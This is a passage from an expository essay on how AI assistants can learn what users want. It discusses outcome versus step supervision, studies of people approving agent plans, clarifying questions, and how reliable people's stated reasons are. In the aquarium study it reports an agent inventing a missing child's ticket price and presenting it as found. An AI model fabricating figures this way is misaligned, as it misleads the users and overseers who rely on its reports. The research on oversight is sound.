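Problems arise when a new agent behaves in ways that are rare in the old data. Researchers measure this with a coverage coefficient. For each situation and action, they divide how often the new agent reaches that situation and takes that action by how often the old agent did. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. They can also calculate the ratio for entire runs.

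These two coefficients can be very different. Suppose the old agent chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and its earlier choices didn't affect the later situations. The new agent always takes the first action, which is twice as often as the old agent did, so the coefficient for single steps is 2. The new agent produces the same run every time, while the old agent had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, so the coefficient for whole runs is 1,024. With 50 steps, the coefficient for whole runs would exceed 10^15, while the coefficient for single steps would still be 2.

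The conventional view was that learning from totals requires good coverage of whole runs, which is hopeless for long tasks. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of single steps is enough. When the learner uses its estimated rewards to predict how well a new agent will do, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where C is the coefficient for single steps, N is the number of reward functions the learner is choosing between, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and n is the number of runs. For a fixed error, n has to grow with the cube of H. That is a polynomial, and much slower than the exponential growth that researchers had feared. Jia and colleagues extended the result to judges who compare two whole runs and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

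For some long tasks, however, the exponential growth is real. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studied tasks that succeed only if every step is right. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the evidence about an earlier one by a factor η, which is below 1. The number of steps back from the result that n runs can evaluate is then roughly

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 runs, a signal of 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 steps. Ten times as many runs would extend it by only 14. If each step blurs the evidence less, with η = 0.90, the same 10,000 runs reach back 72 steps.

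The two theorems don't conflict, because in Emadi's setting even the coefficient for single steps grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen with language models because a model's situation at each step is all the text it has written so far, so two runs that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again. Covering single steps is then as hard as covering whole runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a smaller gap between outcome and step supervision, of order n/log n for a chain of n steps, which is within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

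Jia and colleagues also assume that the total includes everything that matters about the steps. That assumption fails for the confidential report, because pasting it into an outside website doesn't change the total. Comparing totals therefore can't reveal that the user would object, no matter how many are compared. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn to check reasoning from final results alone. These models can learn to judge the steps if the steps largely determine the result, but may not if the connection is loose.

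### Correct steps and wanted steps

All this research checks steps against a known standard of correctness. A labeller can check the algebra without knowing why anyone wants the numerator. But if an assistant shortens the ten-page report by cutting the history of the project, a labeller has to know what the user wants to judge whether that step was right. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) points out that a passage in a long piece of writing can take many valid forms, so it usually has no single correct label. Its method rates passages for quality instead. Quality also depends on the purpose, so a hired annotator who marks each step has to guess that purpose, as does one who compares finished drafts.

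Feedback on steps can reveal something new if it comes from the user. Suppose the user sees two records of work that end in the same three pages. In one, the assistant edits the report on the company's computers, and in the other it uses the outside website. If the user consistently prefers the first, they must care about the method, because the text is the same in both.

That preference still doesn't show why the user cares. The user may want to keep the report confidential, or may distrust that particular website. These are two descriptions of the same choice, as in Anscombe's cases, and which one is correct affects what the assistant may do next. A further comparison could help, such as one involving a website the company has approved for confidential papers. Judgments of steps therefore have the same weakness as judgments of results, but they cover a part of the intention that results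 can leave out.

### Approving a plan before the work starts

By the time a user reads a record of the work, the confidential report may already be on someone else's server. Plan-level feedback can prevent this because the user sees the proposed steps before they are carried out, but only if the user notices what is wrong with them. The best evidence on whether people notice such problems is discouraging.

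*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people supervised an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, in six simulated tasks. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could only watch. The table shows how many people trusted each plan when they couldn't edit it, and how the researchers rated the plans out of 5 before and after editing. The ranges cover the two groups in each condition.

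| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who trusted it | Rating before editing | Average rating after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | puts both transactions in one step | 80–89% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay off a credit card | never looks up the full card number | 79–89% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | has an extra step that matches no available action | 90–97% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
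| Change an alarm | none | 94–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | none | 84–87% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | none | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." But the assistant carried out one action per main step, so with the first plan it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. With the third, it sent the same repair request twice.

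Editing the currency plan raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already good, editing lowered it from 89–95% to 75–82%. Checking each action was more useful in one case, where the plan for Japan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. There, 22–23% of results were correct when people could intervene during the work, compared with 3–6% when they couldn't. Reviewing the plan would not have caught the mismatched itinerary, and most people who could check each action also missed it.

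The participants were doing assigned tasks, and the researchers had fixed the right answers. The flaw in the currency plan was that it broke one of the system's formatting rules, which no ordinary user would care about. So the experiment measures how well people spot errors, and doesn't directly show how well they spot a plan that goes against their own wishes. They might be more alert to a step involving their employer's secrets than to the formatting of a numbered list. But if they overlook steps that go against their wishes, a developer can learn very little from their approval.

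A calculation with invented numbers shows how little approving a plan can reveal about what a user wants. Suppose the plan includes a step that uploads the report to an outside website, and half of all users would object to that. Users who don't mind still reject the plan 5% of the time for other reasons. The table gives the probability that a user objects, depending on whether they approved or rejected the plan and how often users who object notice the step.

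| Users who object and notice the step | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

If most people skim plans, an approval barely changes the initial estimate of 50%, but a rejection is still strong evidence. So a system that assumes users accept what is in every plan they approve will often be wrong.

A user's changes to a plan can reveal much more than a rejection. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that shows users a plan in plain language and lets them rewrite it before the agent starts. In one example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent proposes to search Amazon, but the user believes that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger and changes the plan. The user's request made the goal clear but left out how to reach it, and the edit supplies that.

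Seven of the 12 people who tried the system edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. These edits are direct evidence of intentions, and the participants found them easy to make. Ten participants also tried to change something while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do and wouldn't take up an added option.

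Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a language model playing the user. On 162 research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% when it worked alone to 51.9% when the simulated user knew how a person had solved each question. This gain came from better information about the task. The simulated user had no wishes for the agent to discover, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

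*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports more from the same 12 people. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up, which only three participants noticed. Two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website, said that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

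In a second study, also with 12 people, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. One was a flowchart of the steps the agent had taken. Another gave a short explanation with links to the evidence. The third listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

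The three designs came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. In a third study, an improved version of the list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Still, a list of assumptions seems a better way to find out what a user wants than a list of steps. A user can correct "assumes you are not a resident" because it is a statement about them, but has nothing to disagree with in "Visit the ticket page."

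In another recent study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' mistakes by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. That may be right, but the studies above suggest that people often miss errors in the steps too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise agents in their own work.

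A person can approve a plan carefully and want something different ten minutes later. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study changed their goals after seeing part of the result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had read the menu.

### What people learn from watching each other

People are much better at reading intentions from actions when the actions are another person's. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-old children an adult trying and failing to do something. For example, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell, but a hand slipped off each time, so the children never saw it come apart. When given the toy, they pulled it apart themselves. They completed such acts about as often as children who had watched the adult succeed, and far more often than children who had seen neither a failed nor a successful attempt.

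The adult tried to pull the dumbbell apart but left it in one piece. A child who had seen only that result would have learned nothing about the adult's intention, which was visible in the attempts. When a mechanical device made similar movements and slipped off in the same way, children were about one-sixth as likely to pull the toy apart as when they had watched the adult. Other psychologists have suggested that the movements might show a child what the toy can do, without the child thinking about what the adult wants. That explains part of the finding but doesn't easily explain why the machine's movements had so much less effect.

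In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed that infants also seem to consider what the actor could have done instead. In their experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by pressing it with their forehead. Some infants saw the adult do this while holding a blanket around their shoulders with both hands, and others saw the adult do it with their hands free. When the infants got to try the light a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands used their foreheads, but only 21% of those who had seen the hands occupied. The likely reason is that an adult with free hands must have had some purpose in using their head, while an adult with full hands had no choice. Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation, that the version with free hands may just have been easier to copy because the adult rested their hands on the table, as an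 infant has to do to lean forward.

If the original explanation is right, even infants can tell whether someone chose a method or was forced into it by circumstances. An assistant needs to make the same distinction to learn which methods a user cares about.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model in 2009. Their participants watched a figure move through a simple maze with three possible destinations and judged where it was heading. The model assumes that the figure tends to take efficient routes, and works backwards by Bayes' rule:

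P(goal | path, maze) is proportional to P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal)

If a wall has a gap that leads straight to one destination and the figure walks past it, that destination becomes unlikely. If the wall is solid, walking past the same spot is little evidence against it, because the figure would have had to go round anyway. The model's answers closely matched people's judgments, and the match was best when the model allowed the figure to change its goal on the way. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, the model needs an assumption about how people pursue their goals, in this case that they prefer efficient routes.

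These findings don't carry over directly to a user who judges an agent's steps. The adult with the dumbbell acts on their own intention, and each new attempt adds evidence about it. When a user reviews an agent's plan, the agent supplies the steps and the user supplies only the verdict. One click on "accept" includes no second attempt or detour, and the user may not have considered any alternative. Editing a plan falls somewhere in between, because the user has to produce something and decide what to spend effort on.

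An assistant could learn more by watching the user shorten a report by hand. Someone who cuts the history first, reduces the tables next and never touches the costs shows the order of their priorities, and perhaps that the costs must stay intact. But people delegate work to avoid doing it, so they will rarely give such demonstrations. The assistant would also have to interpret what it sees, as Gergely and his colleagues argued infants do. If the user retypes every figure only because their software can't copy tables, the assistant would be wrong to infer that they want the figures retyped.

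## Whether asking people reveals more than having them choose

An assistant that watches a user retype every figure could ask why. The user might answer in one sentence that the report is for the board, that the board already has the costs, or that the file must stay on the company's computers. A choice between finished drafts records none of these facts. But people don't always know the answer, and they get tired of questions.

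### What requests leave out

To find out what people omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long answer with citations. They selected conversations in which the person had read an answer and then rewritten the question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. Since the sample included only conversations with rewritten questions, the figures don't show how often requests in general are incomplete.

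Coding requests have similar gaps. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for the agent to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes requests that leave open which problem the user wants solved from requests that pose a clear problem but omit facts needed to solve it. "Make this ten-page report shorter" leaves the purpose open and also omits facts. Even a user who mentions the board may forget to add that the board already has the costs. Missing facts are harder to notice because nothing in the wording points to them, so a model can fill them in with assumptions and answer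 confidently.

Language models can sometimes guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but that incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to give worse results after a developer changed the model or the wording. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points on mathematics, medical questions and coding.

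A bad guess about what a user wants can be hard to spot because the user may get a well-sourced answer to a different question. Wen and colleagues removed details from complete research questions and gave both versions to three agents. The answers to the shortened questions served the original purpose less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The agents usually showed no sign of detecting the gap, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality in three of the four conditions, perhaps because the agents detected only the gaps that were hardest to fill.

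*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps. Its 100 programming tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then had to write the software without further help. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

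| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. But getting an answer didn't guarantee that an agent understood it. When the researchers quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, the agents were wrong on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

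The simulated client in these tests knew every requirement, and a second model checked its replies. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) used a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. The agents got more information as they worked, but they forgot requirements and introduced bugs as the feedback accumulated.

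Real users may not know the requirements at all. In an example from Liu and colleagues, payments on a website keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user misunderstands the situation but the evidence is available in the project. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these tasks than when they had the full specification, even though they could ask the user questions.

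The website's owner had always wanted one payment per order, but couldn't have volunteered the missing requirement without knowing the fact that connected this purpose to the code. If an agent had read the logs and asked whether it should check for an earlier charge before trying again, the owner would surely have said yes.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists value a question by how much its answer is expected to improve the result. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply this idea to AI assistants. In simplified notation, the value of a question is

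V = E[max EU(y | answer)] − max EU(y)

Here y is an output, EU(y) is its expected utility given what the assistant knows now, and EU(y | answer) is its expected utility once the assistant has the answer. "Max" selects the best output, and E averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability.

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to ask "Who will read the report?" It assigns equal probability to the user having the reading slot or the board in mind, and it values the drafts by the earlier scores.

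| Draft | Value for the reading slot | Value for the board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without asking, the assistant should deliver B, which is worth 1.5 points on average. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can deliver A for the reading slot or B for the board, each worth 2 points, so the question is worth half a point. If the assistant were already 90% sure that the report was for the board, the question would be worth only 0.1. If the reading slot were tighter and the drafts were worth 3, 1 and 0 to the user with that slot, the question would be worth a full point at even odds, because a wrong guess would lose more points.

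The same formula can be used to value a comparison, in which the assistant shows the user A and B and delivers whichever one the user picks. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a user with the reading slot in mind picks A 73% of the time, and a user with the board in mind picks B 88% of the time. The delivered draft is worth about 1.75 points on average, so the comparison is worth about a quarter of a point, half as much as the question. If users never picked the wrong draft, the comparison and the question would be equally valuable. If users' answers to the question were wrong about one time in six, the question would be worth no more than the comparison. The comparison also requires the assistant to write two drafts and the user to read four pages.

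### Learning which questions to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues at MIT, Dartmouth College and BITS Pilani in India trained an assistant to ask more valuable questions. They started with long descriptions that people had written of photographs. One language model split each description into separate details, such as the colour of a car or the position of a cat. They then removed between one and 15 of these details, favouring the more important ones, and had a model turn the rest into a natural request for an image.

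The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, saw only this request. It could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own description of the image, and a third model checked which of the missing details it contained. The score was

recovered share = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

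For each request, the assistant held 32 conversations. Training made it more likely to behave as it had in the conversations that recovered more of the hidden details than the average for that request. A detail that the assistant could guess without asking would turn up in most of the 32 conversations, so it would earn little credit. The table shows the results on 78 new images when the simulated user answered one question for each hidden detail.

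| Assistant | No questions allowed | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than make better guesses. When the assistant could decide how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. The trained assistant's score also fell, to 69.1%, when simulated users lost patience, and practising with impatient users didn't help.

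The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each person saw six photographs, one at a time, and wrote a request for an image to match each one. The untrained assistant asked questions about three of the photographs and the trained assistant about the other three. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions, but people could stop answering whenever they liked.

The researchers scored the results by cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts or images are. Questions from the trained assistant raised the description's similarity to the reference description by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.018 for the untrained one. For the images, the gains were 0.016 and 0.009. People answered fewer questions from the trained assistant (2.8 compared with 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds compared with 534). But its questions and people's answers to them were longer, so each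 conversation contained about 70 more words.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to ask about missing details, but it doesn't show that asking questions reveals a person's purpose. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. But their training rewards the assistant only for finding out details that appear in the description, not for finding out what the picture is for. In the human study, everyone had the same purpose, to match a photograph, and could look at it while answering, whereas most users who want a shorter report have no finished version to look at.

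An assistant also has to decide when a question is worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't affect the booking, while asking when the user has to arrive may determine which flight to book.

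CLEAT is a training method that measures the value of a question by trying both courses. From the same point in a conversation with a simulated user, the agent continues several times after asking the question and several times without it. The user's hidden goal stays the same throughout. The value of asking question z at point h is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the agent's average success after asking, and V is its average success when it carries on in its own way, which may include asking questions of its own. The earlier formula assumes that the assistant makes the best possible use of an answer, while this one measures what the agent really does with it. An agent that ignores the word "board" gains nothing by asking who will read the report. If it reacts by adding pages of appendices, the value is negative. A small program learns to predict these values, and the system asks the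 question with the highest prediction only if that prediction is above zero.

With Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. In travel planning it reached 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing questions during training by how much information they would yield. This gave worse results than choosing questions without that guidance in two customer-service tests, one for an airline and one for a telecoms company. The informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

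All the users in these tests were simulated and had no other work to do. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that extra questions can take users' effort without improving the result, and that irrelevant answers can distract the agent.

### Questions against choices

Few experiments have compared questions with choices directly. In an early one, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave each of 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions about new cases. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 led the conversation, a method the researchers call GATE. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions,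 or invented examples for people to accept or reject. Other people described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions, and for articles, two more groups labelled existing examples.

The best method depended on the topic. For articles, open questions led to significantly better predictions than labelling existing articles did. For email addresses, only the invented examples significantly improved on predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The example apparently reminded them of a case they had not considered when writing the rule.

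People judged these examples one at a time, so GATE doesn't test asking questions against having people compare outcomes. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used pairs. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model then picks the most informative pair of features to ask about, as Merker's robot did with movements, and GPT-4 turns the pair into a question with sample articles. After each choice, the model updates its estimate of how much the person cares about each feature. About 40 people tried each method for five minutes and then chose between two real articles 15 times.

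When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairs. But pairs gave the best results overall when the statistical model both selected them and made the predictions. That model couldn't use answers to open questions, so nobody tested open questions with the better predictor. The test also favoured pairs, because it consisted of pairwise choices. A test of how well each method could explain why someone reads the news might have ranked them differently.

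Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. One reason is that a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than another. When the researchers reduced OPEN's own estimates to a ranking, its predictions got worse too. A user shortening a report may know that including the costs matters more than brevity, but not know how many extra pages the costs are worth. Comparing a few drafts of different lengths could help settle that.

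### Combining choices with reasons

A system can also have people choose and then ask them why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that if someone mentions the features that mattered, the features they leave out did not matter. Suppose a user picks a three-page report with the costs over a one-page report without them, and says it was because of the costs. The program infers that length was irrelevant, swaps the lengths, and adds a comparison the user never made, in which a one-page report with the costs beats a three-page report without them. If two items differ in six features and only one matters, a single choice yields 31 extra comparisons.

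The extra comparisons are only as accurate as the reason the user gives. If the user picked B because it was longer but thinks the costs decided it, the invented comparison is false, and the program will learn the wrong reason more firmly than it would have from the choice alone.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people who compared mushrooms that differed in features such as colour, smell and weight. The program learned the goal from fewer comparisons when people also gave reasons, especially when only a few features counted. Naming the important features didn't take people significantly longer than choosing alone. But the experimenters had taught the participants a scoring rule, so the study shows that people can report a reason they were given and doesn't test whether they know their own reasons.

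*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that lets people correct what a program infers about them. The method first asks a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It then condenses these reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and finds how strongly each option shows each dimension. After every choice, the person sees three inferences in plain words, such as that they like emotional films. In one version, people can keep or remove each inference. In another, they can change its strength on a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

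The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well the program predicted choices it had not learned from. The first row of the table compares the named dimensions with the same number of random ones. The other rows show what people's corrections added to the named dimensions.

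| Change in correct predictions, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| People adjust the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. The −0.7 is not significant, so keeping or removing inferences about films had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants still clearly preferred the description of their tastes that used those corrections. Perhaps they approved of a flattering or familiar picture of themselves. Or the corrections may have improved the description in ways that predicting choices doesn't measure. The pantry owner who finishes every bag of Doritos would be right to reject the inference that they want more, even though removing it would make the program worse at predicting what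 they eat. The film experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### How far to trust the answers

The best-known evidence against trusting people's reports of their own reasons comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked shoppers which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, using plausible general theories about why anyone would choose such a thing.

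A judge who says "I chose B because it includes the costs" may have chosen it because it was on the right. In Wu's experiment, the judges who defended replies they had rejected also gave sensible reasons. An assistant that accepts such explanations as true could learn less from them than from the choices, because a developer can at least detect an effect of position on choices by swapping the drafts.

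Anscombe's view of intention seems to support asking. She held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. The man at the pump doesn't have to watch his arm to find out that he is filling the cistern. In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man's mistake is in what he did. A user's statement that the report is for the board works like the shopping list. If that user then picks A by mistake, the statement is still true and the choice is wrong. A dataset of comparisons is more like the detective's record, and it contains no such statement to check the choice against.

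The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different questions. The shoppers were wrong about what had caused a choice they had just made. A user who is asked what the report is for only has to say what they are trying to do. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more about their own plans than an observer does. The question "Why did you pick B?" falls between these cases, because a sincere judge can be wrong about which want led to the choice.

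So asking people about their purpose is usually safer than asking them to explain a choice. Even so, people can know their purpose without knowing what will serve it. The user knows they want the board to decide, but whether the board needs the costs depends on the board. The user also can't report an intention about the appendix if they have never thought about it.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. "Would you like the costs included?" implies that a careful person would say yes, while "Who will read the report?" is much less leading. Ready-made inferences carry a similar risk. In one version of the system built by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the program preselects a level on the scale, and users may leave it there only because they didn't bother to move it. As in opinion surveys, an option such as "no preference" or "you decide" would keep some people from inventing an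 answer.

In the GATE experiments, Li and colleagues compared the later decisions of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a description without being questioned. They found no sign that the questions had changed what people wanted, but with only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, the experiments could have missed a small effect. Some of Handa's participants noticed another problem with open questions. One complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

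Users have limited patience for answering questions, even neutral ones. Participants in the image study were paid and offered a bonus for good results, but they typically answered only about three questions per picture. A user in a hurry may answer only one. An assistant should therefore start with the question whose answer is most likely to change the draft, according to the formula for the value of a question. If the user wants a shorter report, the assistant should probably ask first who will read it.

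Some people discover what they want only when they see it, like the participant who accepted the .edu address. For them, a draft can replace a question. If seeing B makes a user want the costs, the assistant can ask whether that is because of the board or because the user always wants figures, since the answer affects the next report. But seeing a draft won't prompt the user to mention that the file is confidential, so the assistant has to ask before it uploads anything, unless the user has already ruled out outside websites.
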